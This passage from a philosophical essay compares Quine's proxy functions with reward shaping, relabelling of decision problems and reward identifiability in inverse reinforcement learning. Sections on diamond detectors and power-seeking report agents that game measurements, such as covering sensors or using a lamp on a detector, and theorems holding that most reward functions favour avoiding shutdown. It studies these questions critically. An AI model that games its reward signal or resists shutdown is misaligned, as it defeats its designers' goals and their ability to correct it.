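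This supports the units view, since it leaves no hidden fact about which reward in the class is the true one. But it also makes the reward a poor explanation of the behaviour. If the robot's reward for the detour is just the logarithm of how often it takes the detour, citing the reward doesn't explain why the robot takes it. The class still tells us something beyond the observed behaviour, because it ranks policies that the robot has never followed. But this ranking depends on the assumption that the robot is pursuing a reward in the way the model describes.

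Behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has a reward of this kind. If a jammed wheel sends the robot through the third exit 90% of the time, then under the model the robot strongly prefers the third exit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* warns that the reward implied by the model may not be the agent's own.

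Economists usually pick a different member of the class by setting the reward for some reference action to a known value. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the reference action has a reward of zero. This may be a convention, like putting 0°C at the freezing point of water. But researchers sometimes choose the value from outside knowledge, such as records of how patients fared under standard care. They are then treating one member of the class as correct, which makes sense only if they could measure the reward in another way.

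### Whether reference is redundant too

Davidson also compared schemes of reference to temperature scales. Pietroski defends the comparison by pointing out that "no fact settles which temperature scale is correct" doesn't imply "no fact settles what the temperature is". He also uses the comparison against Quine's argument that translation would remain open even if we knew all the physical facts. We could know everything about how molecules move and still have a choice of scale for reporting the temperature.

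Reference is still useful. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, explains what Davidson needs it for. A language with ten names and ten simple predicates has a hundred sentences like "Asa runs". We could learn separately when each sentence is true, or we could learn what the ten names refer to and what the ten predicates apply to, which is twenty facts instead of a hundred. Once the language includes "Something runs", a list of such sentences is no longer enough, because the runner may not have a name.

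An interpreter needs some scheme of reference, as a physicist needs some temperature scale, but the scheme needn't be the ordinary one, since any proxy function supplies another that works equally well. Davidson called reference a "theoretical construct" whose only function is to help state when sentences are true.

She does have to stick to her choice. Williams begins *The price of inscrutability* by remarking that our reasoning depends on signs keeping their meaning from moment to moment. If "London" changed its referent between the premises of an argument, true premises could lead to a false conclusion, much as adding Celsius readings to Fahrenheit readings gives a meaningless total.

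George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson as holding that, once we give up the myth of meanings, the legitimate question is "what is invariant". We can answer this question for proxy functions with the test from measurement theory. Suppose we interpret a speaker in our own words, whose meanings we hold fixed. "Her name 'London' refers to a city" fails the test, because on another scheme the name refers to Everest. "Her sentence 'London is foggy' is true" passes. "Her names 'London' and 'Everest' refer to different things" also passes, because a proxy function never maps two objects to the same one.

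Quine expressed a similar thought in the slogan "Save the structure and you save all", which Kemp quotes, though he didn't mean that only structures exist. Kemp doubts whether a theory and its reinterpretation by a proxy function are really alternatives, since they may mean the same thing. Davidson thought that even making reference relative to a choice of translation manual went too far. He held that the choice settles only "the way we answer questions about reference, not reference itself".

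The comparison with units works less well for words than for rewards. The number 32 is only a label for water's freezing point in Fahrenheit, but London is what "London" is supposed to be about. To treat London as a mere label too, we must already accept Quine's premise that an interpretation only has to get the sentences right. Anyone who thinks that a name's connection to its bearer is one of the facts to be captured will reject that premise. The corresponding premise about rewards, that a reward only has to rank policies, is easier to accept because engineers write rewards for that purpose.

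### Adding up rewards across agents

The main objection to the view is that scale matters when we add the rewards of different agents. Suppose A and B must jointly choose between x and y. A values x at 1 and y at 0, while B values x at 0 and y at 2. The sum is 1 for x and 2 for y, so they choose y. Tripling A's rewards doesn't change the choices A would make alone, but it raises the sum for x to 3, so the joint choice changes to x.

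The objection applies to scaling but not to shaping. If we shape A's reward, the values of x and y from the same starting state change by the same amount, and so do the two sums. The same is true for an engineer who combines two rewards for a single robot, one for speed and one for safety. She can ignore a difference in potentials, but doubling one reward may change what the robot does.

A defender can reply that we shouldn't have expected the sum to make sense, because adding A's 1 to B's 0 is like adding a Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit one. If we may rescale each agent's rewards separately, "The sum favours y" fails the test for meaningfulness, but that doesn't make A's preferences any less definite. To add A's rewards to B's, we also need a conversion rate between the two units, and neither agent's preferences contain it.

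A neutral exchange rate is hard to find. If we give each agent's best option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, x and y tie, but this assumes that the choice matters equally to both agents, even if A could lose a finger and B could lose only a biscuit.

Another possibility is to use the randomness of the agents' choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* follows the usual practice of setting the amount of randomness to 1 and measuring rewards in those units. On that scale, an agent who picks x over y 73% of the time values x 1 unit more than y, and an agent who picks x 95% of the time values it 3 units more. Tripling A's rewards would then visibly change A's behaviour. But A may choose more consistently because A is paying more attention, and that would be an odd reason to give A more weight.

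We could also use John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which doesn't need an exchange rate. It chooses the option with the largest product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose that both would get 0 without one, and that a compromise z is worth 0.6 to A and 1 to B. The product is 0 for x, 0 for y and 0.6 for z. If we triple A's rewards, the products become 0, 0 and 1.8, so the rule still chooses z. But it ignores how much more one agent has at stake than the other, which many people would want a joint decision to take into account.

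The reply therefore shows only that A's own preferences can be definite even though their scale is arbitrary. But most of us think that losing a finger is worse for A than losing a biscuit is for B. If that is a fact, A's choices alone don't reveal it, and a scale that captured it would be more than a convention. The test proposed by Skalse and colleagues correctly implies that the difference in scale doesn't matter for predicting what a reward-maximising agent will do, but does distort the result when its rewards are added to someone else's.

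A similar problem arises when we interpret two speakers. If we apply one proxy function to A's words and another to B's, each speaker's own sentences keep their truth values, but "A and B use 'London' for the same thing" may become false. Speakers who talk to each other can prevent this, because they accept sentences that connect their words, such as "What you call London is what I call London". To keep that sentence true, an interpreter has to give "London" the same referent for both speakers. A's and B's separate choices do not connect their units of reward in this way.

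## The view that reward shaping is the wrong counterpart of a proxy function

A third view rejects the pairing of proxy functions with shaping because only proxy functions change what symbols refer to. A proxy function can make "London" refer to Everest. When a designer gives the workshop a potential of 10, the reward for entering it changes from 0 to 9, but "workshop" still refers to the workshop.

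Shaping can make a true sentence about rewards false, which a proxy function never does. For example, "Entering the workshop earns 0" is true of the delivery robot's original rewards but false of the shaped ones. Shaping is more like the choice between two theories that assign the universe different geometries, since these disagree about the same objects but predict the same observations.

### Relabelling a whole decision problem

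On this view, the true counterpart of a proxy function renames everything in an MDP at once. Take a one-to-one function f that pairs each state s with a state f(s) of a second MDP, leaving none out. For each s, take another one-to-one function gₛ that pairs the actions available in s with those available in f(s). Then carry everything else along:

- Taking gₛ(a) in f(s) leads to f(s') with the same probability, and for the same reward, as taking a in s leads to s'.
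- The new problem starts in f(s) as often as the old one starts in s.
- A policy π becomes the policy that takes gₛ(a) in f(s) as often as π takes a in s.

Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, call a mapping of this kind an isomorphism.

Every policy has the same value after the relabelling. Under a policy π, the probability of any finite path of states and actions is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the dynamics' probabilities for the next states. The relabelled path has the same factors, so it has the same probability under the relabelled policy, and it earns the same rewards. Each path in the new problem comes from exactly one path in the old, because the functions are one-to-one and onto. The two expected returns therefore average the same numbers with the same weights. This holds for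 any number of steps, so it also holds in the limit.

Relabelling matches Quine's theorem more closely than shaping does. It preserves every policy's value from every state, whereas shaping can change which starting state has the highest value.

### A corridor and its mirror image

Suppose a robot lives in a corridor of three cells and can move left or right. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. It earns 1 for each step that finishes in the right-hand cell and 0 for any other. The best policy is to always move right. Once the robot reaches the right-hand cell, it can push against the wall and earn 1 per step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

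Let f swap the two end cells and leave the middle one in place, and let every gₛ swap the two moves. The dynamics stay the same because the corridor is symmetric, but the reward and the best policy change.

| | Original model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cell | right | left |
| Best policy | always move right | always move left |
| Best return from the left cell | 9 | 10 |
| Best return from the middle cell | 10 | 10 |
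| Best return from the right cell | 10 | 9 |

In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto give a similar example. They reflect a square grid about its diagonal, swapping north with east and south with west. The goal stays where it was, so the problem doesn't change, whereas reflecting the corridor moves the reward to the other end.

The two models of the corridor are equally good as mathematics. But someone who watches the actual robot and can tell the cells apart sees it go right. The swapped model puts the reward at the left end and predicts that the robot will go left, so she rejects it. She couldn't reject a shaped reward this way, however well she knew the cells.

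To make the swapped model fit, we have to reinterpret something inside the robot. Suppose its sensors set a number in its memory to 1 in the left cell, 2 in the middle cell and 3 in the right cell. Its program attaches the reward to the number 3 and always sends motor signal B, which drives the wheels to the right. We would naturally take 3 to stand for the right cell and B for moving right.

We could instead read 3 as standing for the left cell, 1 for the right cell and B for moving left. On this reading, the robot has the swapped model's goal and still goes right, but only because it is constantly mistaken. When it is in the left cell, its memory represents it as being in the right cell, and when it tries to go left, it goes right. This is like the speaker who means the opposite of what we thought and also believes the opposite.

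A proxy function avoids the mistakes by also reinterpreting the relation between the robot and the cell. We can call the two end cells opposite each other, and the middle cell opposite itself. The number 3 still refers to the left cell, but the memory now records which cell the robot is *opposite*. When the memory holds 3, the robot is in the right cell, which is opposite the left one, so the memory is correct. Signal B now stands for moving so as to be opposite a cell further left, which is what happens when the robot sends it. The reward is for being opposite the left cell.

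No behaviour could count against this reading, because the robot is opposite the left cell exactly when it is in the right one. The new referent for 3 and the new relation cancel out, just as the new referents for "London" and "is foggy" did. So on this view, inscrutability arises when we ask what an agent's internal states represent, which is a separate question from how much reward the agent gets in each state.

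### Diamonds and diamond detectors

The question is more practical when an internal state could represent either a thing or the evidence for it. Suppose a mining robot has a detector that lights up when the robot digs up a diamond, and a state in its program that triggers a reward. The reward might be for diamonds or for detector readings. If the detector lights up for all diamonds and nothing else, whatever the robot does, then every policy earns the same under both rewards and no behaviour can distinguish them.

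Now suppose the robot can also shine a lamp into the detector. Digging up a diamond takes three steps, and the reward of 1 arrives on the third, so digging is worth 0.9² = 0.81 under either reward. The lamp sets off the detector in one step. That is worth 1 if the reward is for readings and 0 if it is for diamonds, so one robot uses the lamp and the other digs. (Each robot gets only one attempt.)

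This test separates the two rewards only if the robot has an option that brings readings without diamonds, or diamonds without readings, knows what that option does, and gains enough from it to change its choice. The lamp is such an option, but the robot will still dig under both rewards if its model of the world doesn't include the lamp's effect on the detector. It will also dig under both if setting up the lamp takes four steps, since a reading is then worth only 0.729.

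Researchers have seen simulated agents pursue a measurement instead of what it was meant to measure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another case, an agent trained to open chests with keys also developed the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

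de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, discusses the choice from the designer's side. A goal about the agent's own sensory inputs is easier to specify, because the list of possible inputs stays the same even if the agent's theory of the world changes. But de Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory, since designers care about the outside world and an agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

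An observer's purpose determines whether she needs to know which reward the robot has. According to Skalse, people who infer an agent's rewards to imitate it don't need to know its true intentions as long as the imitation works, but people who want to understand the agent do. Someone copying the mining robot for use in a mine without lamps belongs to the first group.

But the detector example falls short of Quine's thesis. We can use a lamp to tell diamonds from detector readings, so the question is at most underdetermined until somebody brings a lamp. For a true proxy, we could use one of Quine's own examples, the whole universe minus a given object, which Kemp calls the object's "cosmic complement". Suppose the robot's internal state refers to the complement of a diamond, and we reinterpret "digs up" so that it relates the robot to the complements of the things it digs up. No lamp could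 distinguish this interpretation from the ordinary one, because the robot digs up a diamond exactly when it "digs up" the diamond's complement.

### Merging states

Quine at first let several objects share a proxy, and decision problems have a counterpart of this too. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) uses homomorphisms to shrink large problems. These are like isomorphisms, except that they may map several states to one state and several actions to one action. The rewards must still match, and the probability of reaching a merged state must equal the total probability of reaching the states merged into it.

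Suppose the robot in the corridor earns 1 for finishing a step in either end cell. We can merge the two end cells into a single state, "end", and replace the moves left and right with "outward" and "inward". Outward means left in the left cell and right in the right cell, and both moves from the middle cell count as outward. The best policy in this two-state problem is always to move outward, which is worth 10 from either state.

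We then have to lift this policy back to the full corridor, where the robot in the middle must go one way or the other. As *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains, Ravindran and Barto divide the probability equally, so the robot goes each way with probability 1/2. They prove that lifting an optimal policy in this way always gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

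Merging does lose some of the other policies. A robot that always moves right goes inward from the left cell and outward from the right cell, with returns of 9 and 10 respectively. The merged problem has only one state for both ends, so it has no policy that corresponds to always moving right. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that a homomorphism preserves a policy's values exactly if the policy also treats merged situations alike. One-to-one relabelling needs no such condition. Many-to-one proxies had a similar fault, since they made it impossible to count people who earned the same salary.

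Merging requires some redundancy in the problem, which can be hard to find. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that finding the symmetries of an MDP, meaning the relabellings that leave it unchanged, is about as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Quine doesn't need to search for symmetries, because he can use any one-to-one function and reinterpret the predicates to fit it.

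### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent may have to translate its own goal when it changes its mind about what the world contains. In de Blanc's example, an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the agent can no longer tell from its goal what to aim for.

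de Blanc's proposal is to map each state of the new model to states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to. The names of the states should make no difference, and if the two models are isomorphic, the mapping should be an isomorphism. When they aren't, de Blanc looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's transitions and sensory readings as accurately as possible.

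de Blanc tested this on a corridor that an agent believes to have four cells and then finds to have five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The best mapping from ten runs of a simple search sent each new end to the corresponding old end. It sent the new middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal was therefore still the right end. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the new fourth cell would have inherited its full value and the new middle cell about half.

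Even if names don't matter, the method never maps the right end to the left, because de Blanc keeps the agent's sensory readings and motor commands fixed, as properties of its body. If the method could swap those too, the mirror image would fit just as well, and the agent could end up at the wrong end. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors.

Fixing the readings and commands determines how the new model corresponds to the old one, but not what either model refers to. If the old model's states referred to the cells opposite the agent, the new model's states could too, and de Blanc's mapping would be the same.

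### Moving only the rewards

Some well-known theorems involve permuting rewards without relabelling anything else. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) keeps the states, actions and dynamics fixed and changes which states get which rewards. In the three-cell corridor, moving the reward from the right cell to the left one makes the robot go left. The reward table is the same as in the swapped model, but the cells keep their identities, so the robot has a new goal. This is like making "London" refer to Everest without reinterpreting "is foggy".

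Turner and colleagues study what holds for most of the permutations. Suppose a robot that maximises its long-run average reward can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three resting places in six ways. Shutting down is best in the two where it gets the 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one option leads to a larger set of resting places that contains a copy of the other's, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They conclude that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

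Later work has strengthened the theorem and questioned its use. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* includes an environment with four places to rest, one of which is shutdown, and proves that at least half the permutations favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this bound to three-quarters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power differently and finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, in which case the results don't help predict what the agent will do. It argues that the results are more likely to be predictive if agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

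Thorstad objects that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 is unlikely to have had those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes most permutations favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

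Thorstad also raises an objection about how we count states. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two corners, the highest of ten different rewards falls in Dreamland in 80% of the permutations, so entering it is now best under most of them. If the agent values all the dream states alike, as a defender could say an intelligent agent would, a homomorphism can merge them into one, and the share falls back to a third. Merging equivalent states can therefore change what is best under most permutations, even though it never changes which policy is best for a given reward.

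### Whether a shared form is enough

A defender of pairing proxy functions with reward shaping can reply that an analogy needs only a common form, and that it doesn't matter whether the hidden assignments are of referents or of numbers.

This reply is right about the mathematics, since the definitions that Skalse and colleagues use to compare sources of evidence work for either.

But the common form can't show that there is no fact about which assignment is correct. The two theories of geometry share that form, yet Quine thought there was a fact about which is right. His conclusion about reference also rests on his view of which facts bear on meaning, and the shaping theorem has no comparable premise. The conclusion that an agent has no real reward needs a separate argument about what having a reward consists in.

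The claim that shaping is the *wrong* counterpart is also too strong, since relabelling is an imperfect match as well. Relabelling changes what the symbols stand for and preserves every value, as a proxy function should, but an observer can rule it out by seeing which way the robot goes, unless she also reinterprets the robot's internal states. Shaping doesn't change what the symbols stand for, but an observer can't rule it out by watching the robot's choices.

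Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have good reason to study shaping instead of relabelling. They usually define the states themselves, so they know what each state represents and lack only the rewards. But an engineer who finds a 9 beside "state 3" in the memory of an undocumented robot doesn't know what state 3 represents, and even if she did, the 9 might come from a shaping potential.

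## Whether equivalent assignments stay equivalent when circumstances change

The views considered so far disagree about the range of circumstances in which equivalent assignments should stay equivalent. If two rewards differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, the same actions should be optimal under both in every environment. So if different actions are optimal in a new environment, the rewards were different all along, and the first environment did not reveal the difference. It is easier to start with rewards, because we can change one part of a decision problem at a time and calculate the result.

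### A new discount factor

The delivery robot's original rewards are 4 for going direct, 0 for entering the workshop and 6 for leaving it. Giving the workshop a potential of 10 changes the last two to 9 and −4. Suppose we lower the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 and leave both sets of rewards as they are.

| | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Return, direct | 4 | 4 |
| Return, detour, at 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
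| Return, detour, at 0.5 | 3 | 7 |

The robot should now take the direct route under the original rewards and the detour under the shaped ones, because the added rewards no longer cancel. The designer added 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the workshop, but the robot now discounts the 10 it loses on leaving to 5, so the added rewards make the detour worth 4 more.

A potential of X at the workshop changes the detour's return by (0.9 − γ)X, where γ is the new discount factor. If X is large enough in magnitude, a tiny change in the discount factor can change which route the robot takes. With a potential of −200, the robot gets −180 for entering the workshop and 206 for leaving it, so the detour is still worth 5.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, the detour is worth 5.34 under the original rewards but only 3.34 under the shaped ones, so the robot with shaped rewards takes the direct route.

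Skalse proves a general result of this kind, using a STARC distance that is 0 when two rewards order all policies alike and has a maximum of 1. Suppose we learn about a reward from behaviour under one discount factor and want to use it under another. If we can't detect shaping from the behaviour, the worst-case distance between rewards that fit the behaviour is 1, however close the two discount factors are. The only exceptions are environments in which the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

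An observer who is wrong about the discount factor has a similar problem even if the factor never changes. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.5, so the robot goes direct, and the observer knows every reward except the one for leaving the workshop. If she assumes a discount factor of 0.9, she will conclude that leaving earns at most 4/0.9, or about 4.4, when it earns 6. Skalse points out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell from a policy which discount factor produced it.

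A defender of the units view can reply that we should have redone the conversion. With a discount factor of 0.5, a potential of 10 at the workshop gives 5 for entering and −4 for leaving, so the detour is worth 5 − 2 = 3, as it is under the original rewards. On this view, a reward expresses preferences only together with a discount factor, much as a number of degrees gives a temperature only with a scale. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has inferred a reward from behaviour, because she doesn't know which potential her numbers already include and so can't redo the conversion.

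### New dynamics

Shaping doesn't depend on the dynamics, but next-state redistribution does. Suppose a robot moves on a grid whose opposite edges join up, so that it never meets a wall. The floor is slippery, so whichever way the robot tries to go, it is equally likely to move straight ahead or to slide onto either neighbouring diagonal. Its reward depends on the direction in which it actually moves. The table is adapted from one of Skalse's examples, with two numbers changed so that the averages match exactly.

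| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 |
| Up and right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down and right | 1 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 0 |
| Down and left | −1 | −1 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up and left | −1 | −3 |

Trying to go right earns 1 on average under A, and (3 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under B. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Every policy therefore has the same value under both rewards, and the best policy is always to try to go right.

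If someone dries the floor, the robot always moves the way it tries to go. Going right then earns 1 under A and −1 under B, and going left earns the reverse. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that goes right forever gets 10 under A and −10 under B, the worst possible return under B. The two rewards now rank all policies in opposite orders, though nobody could have told them apart by watching the robot on the slippery floor.

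Drying the floor only slightly can have the same effect with a more extreme reward. Suppose reward C gives 51 for moving up-right, −49 for right, 49 for left and −51 for up-left, and otherwise agrees with A. C also has the same averages as A on the slippery floor. If the chance of sliding onto each diagonal falls from 33⅓% to 32%, trying to go right gives an average of −1 under C, and trying to go left gives 1. Skalse proves that the worst-case distance is again 1 after any change in the dynamics, even one that affects only one action in one state. This applies to everything we can compute from Q-values, including the choices of both optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents.

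If every action has only one possible outcome, redistribution changes only the rewards for steps that can't happen, but a change in the dynamics can make such a step possible. If the delivery robot's direct route began to lead to the workshop one time in a hundred, the reward for that outcome could be zero or minus a million, and we couldn't tell which from the robot's earlier behavior.

These results describe worst cases, which are strange; reward C is one that few designers would write. Skalse notes that a change in the dynamics may do less damage if the reward never depends on an action's outcome, because there is then nothing to redistribute.

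Shaping and positive scaling preserve the policy ordering under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Skalse also proves that they are the only changes that preserve an agent's preferences between all lotteries over trajectories from the same starting state. The proof resembles the way we placed Milan between home and Rome. Every trajectory from a state has a return between the best and the worst, so the agent is indifferent between that trajectory and some gamble on the best and worst trajectories. A second reward that gives the same preferences must make the agent indifferent between the same options, so its returns are a positive multiple of the first reward's returns plus a constant, which is what shaping and scaling produce.

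However, some lotteries over trajectories can't arise from any policy in any environment, so a few other changes also preserve the policy ordering under all dynamics. Suppose an agent gets reward only for pressing a button in one room. Each press gives 1 if the agent stays in the room and 0.5 if it ends up next door. Swapping the two amounts is neither shaping nor scaling, but under any dynamics, both versions rank policies by how often they press the button, with later presses counting for less.

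### Tasks that end

In a task that ends, shaping is safe only if every final state has a potential of zero. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) examined what goes wrong when final states have different potentials. If a robot can choose between two exits worth 4 and 5, it should take the second. But if the first exit has a potential of 10 and everything else has 0, shaping adds 9 after discounting, so the robot takes the first exit for a total of 13.

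Grześ points out that omitting the shaping reward on the last step only moves the problem back one step. If the room before the first exit has a potential of 10, the robot gains 9 on entering the room, and no later shaping reward cancels that gain.

Engineers often stop a trial after a fixed number of steps, so any state can be the last. Grześ solves this by treating a state's potential as zero only when the trial stops there, so the same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it.

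With several agents, an uncancelled potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In a game that Grześ discusses, the first player can lead both players to a safe outcome worth 9. Otherwise they each choose an action, and get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Mismatched actions are not an equilibrium, because the first player would do better to take the safe outcome. But if the game ends after a mismatch and that outcome has a potential of 25, it is worth −10 + 25 = 15 without discounting. Mismatched actions are then an equilibrium, and better for the players than any other outcome.

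### Agents that are still learning

The shaping theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent has to find that policy first. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step from s to s', it moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward plus γ times its highest estimate at s'. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding shaping rewards affects this kind of learner in the same way as adding Φ(s) to every starting estimate at each state s.

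To see why, we can follow two delivery robots on their first trip through the workshop. Each moves its estimates halfway to the target, and γ is 0.9. One receives the shaped rewards, 9 and −4, and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives the original rewards, 0 and 6, and starts with its estimate for leaving the workshop at 10.

| Estimate after one trip | Shaped rewards | Higher starting estimate |
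|---|---|---|
| Entering the workshop | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Leaving the workshop | −2 | 8 |

On entering the workshop, the first robot's target is 9 + 0.9 × 0 and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 10, so both are 9. On leaving, the first moves from 0 halfway to −4, and the second from 10 halfway to 6. Their estimates for the workshop still differ by 10, the workshop's potential. Wiewiora shows by induction that this difference remains however long they learn. Since the two robots' estimates differ by the same amount for every action in a state, they choose alike as long as their choices depend only on the differences between each robot's own estimates, which is true of most methods.

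A third robot has the original rewards, and its estimates all start at 0. After trying each route once, it values entering the workshop at 0 and going direct at 2, so it prefers to go direct until it has tried the detour a few more times. The first two robots already value entering the workshop at 4.5, so they prefer the detour. With enough exploration, all three will settle on the detour.

We could therefore detect shaping by watching a robot learn, but only if we knew its starting estimates. A robot with shaped rewards and low starting estimates is indistinguishable from one with the original rewards and higher starting estimates. As with beliefs and desires, we can't infer either the rewards or the estimates without assuming something about the other.

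Recent experiments suggest that bad shaping can disrupt learning without changing the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a window or turning on a light. The arm earned a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was where it should be, and 0 otherwise. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, compared pairs of camera images and labelled which was closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko used these labels to train a potential function.

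On each of the five tasks in Müller and Kudenko's main comparison, the arm learned faster with this shaping than without it. On a button-pressing task, it even learned faster than with a hand-designed reward, although the model's judgements were right only 59% of the time. When they directly added a reward learned from such judgements, instead of using it as a potential, the results were similar on two tasks, but the arm often settled on worse behaviour on the other three.

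They also replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could control. When most of its judgements were wrong, the potential encouraged the arm to avoid the goal, and the arm made less progress at first than one without shaping. Even when every judgement was wrong, the arm still learned to maximise the true reward. It eventually did better than the arm without shaping, perhaps because the wrong judgements made it explore more.

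Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change the best policy either, but it can determine whether an agent finds that policy in the time available. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a grid from corner to corner, with its estimates all starting at −1, 0 or 1. In each case, only one of the constants they tried, the one that cancelled the starting estimates, led to the shortest route within 250,000 steps. When the estimates started at 1, for example, they had to subtract 1 from every potential, which by Wiewiora's theorem has the same effect as starting the estimates at 0.

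When each step on the grid carried a penalty of 1, even the right constant worked only some of the time. It made the potentials so negative that ending a trial anywhere gave the agent a large positive reward. In some runs the agent reached the goal quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier trial had run out of time. Each step also carries a penalty of 1 in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Only two of the constants worked reliably there, and the better one added back the 1 that each step took away.

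### New evidence about what exists

An interpreter who uses a proxy function also needs a rule for reinterpreting predicates as circumstances change. Suppose again that f sends London to Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London. If she lists Everest as the only thing "is foggy" applies to, then when the fog lifts, "London is foggy" becomes false on the ordinary interpretation but stays true on hers. If she instead uses the rule that "is foggy" applies to whatever is f of a foggy thing, the things it applies to change with the weather, just as shaping adjusts to a new discount factor if the designer recalculates the rewards. She also has to apply the rule to any new words the speaker learns. If "is snowy" kept its ordinary meaning, "London is snowy" would be true whenever it snowed on Everest.

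Reynolds describes a change that this rule doesn't cover. On the new interpretation, "London is foggy" amounts to "the proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy". Suppose London's proxy is Everest, and we found strong evidence that Everest had never existed, while London stayed as foggy as ever. We would still accept "London is foggy", but we would reject the proxy version because we would no longer think London had a proxy. The two sentences are therefore associated with different experiences, so by Quine's own standards one translates the speaker's sentence better than the other.

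Everest does exist, so this evidence would be misleading. But Quine's translator relies on which situations would lead people to accept or reject a sentence, and misleading situations count too.

Reynolds considers several repairs. We could choose proxies we can't help believing in, such as numbers, mapping London to 1, Everest to 2, the Moon to 3 and each number n to n + 3. But Quine held that experience could in principle make us revise even mathematics. The conclusion would also be weaker, since "London" could refer only to London or to something whose existence no experience could make us doubt. A more promising repair is to let London's proxy be Everest if Everest exists and London itself if it doesn't. If we stopped believing in Everest, we would then take London to be its own proxy, and would still accept both sentences.

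Reynolds's second objection, which applies even if this works, is that the two sentences have different implications. From "London is foggy" we can infer that something is London and that something is foggy. From "the proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy" we can also infer that London has a proxy. This difference matters because Quine's translator considers how sentences are logically related as well as when people accept them.

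The philosopher Alexander George pointed out that this mismatch would arise even if the function sent everything to itself and so changed no word's referent. The mismatch therefore seems to have nothing to do with reference. Reynolds replies that it still blocks Quine's argument. Quine reasoned that all evidence for reference is evidence for translation, and that the two interpretations are equally good as translations. If they aren't equally good, he needs another reason to think the evidence for reference is equal.

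Quine would probably answer that Reynolds is comparing the wrong sentences. In the passage Reynolds quotes, Quine leaves every sentence as it was, "letter for letter", and changes only the objects assigned to its words. The speaker never mentions proxies. The long sentence is the interpreter's description of how she has assigned the objects, and she can translate "London is foggy" as "London is foggy" whichever objects she assigns.

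Reynolds anticipates this kind of answer. He says the interpreter can derive the ordinary translation from the strange assignments only if she adds a statement of what the proxy function does. But she can still derive the long translation, so her theory gives every sentence two translations that aren't equally good.

Quine can add that he defined a proxy function over the objects in "our purported universe". If we stop believing in Everest, our purported universe changes, and we need a new function, such as one that swaps London and the Moon. Evidence can rule out any particular proxy function in this way, but some alternative to the ordinary interpretation will always remain as long as we believe in at least two things. I think this saves the claim that reference is inscrutable, though the ordinary interpretation has a practical advantage, because someone who uses it doesn't have to reassign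 "London" when she changes her mind about Everest.

One could also use a proxy function to reinterpret the words of Reynolds's objection, including "Everest" and "exists". Reynolds allows that this might protect Quine's thesis from refutation, but it can't persuade anyone to adopt the thesis, because only someone who already accepts it would regard the reinterpreted objection as equally good.

### Reference that shifts during an argument

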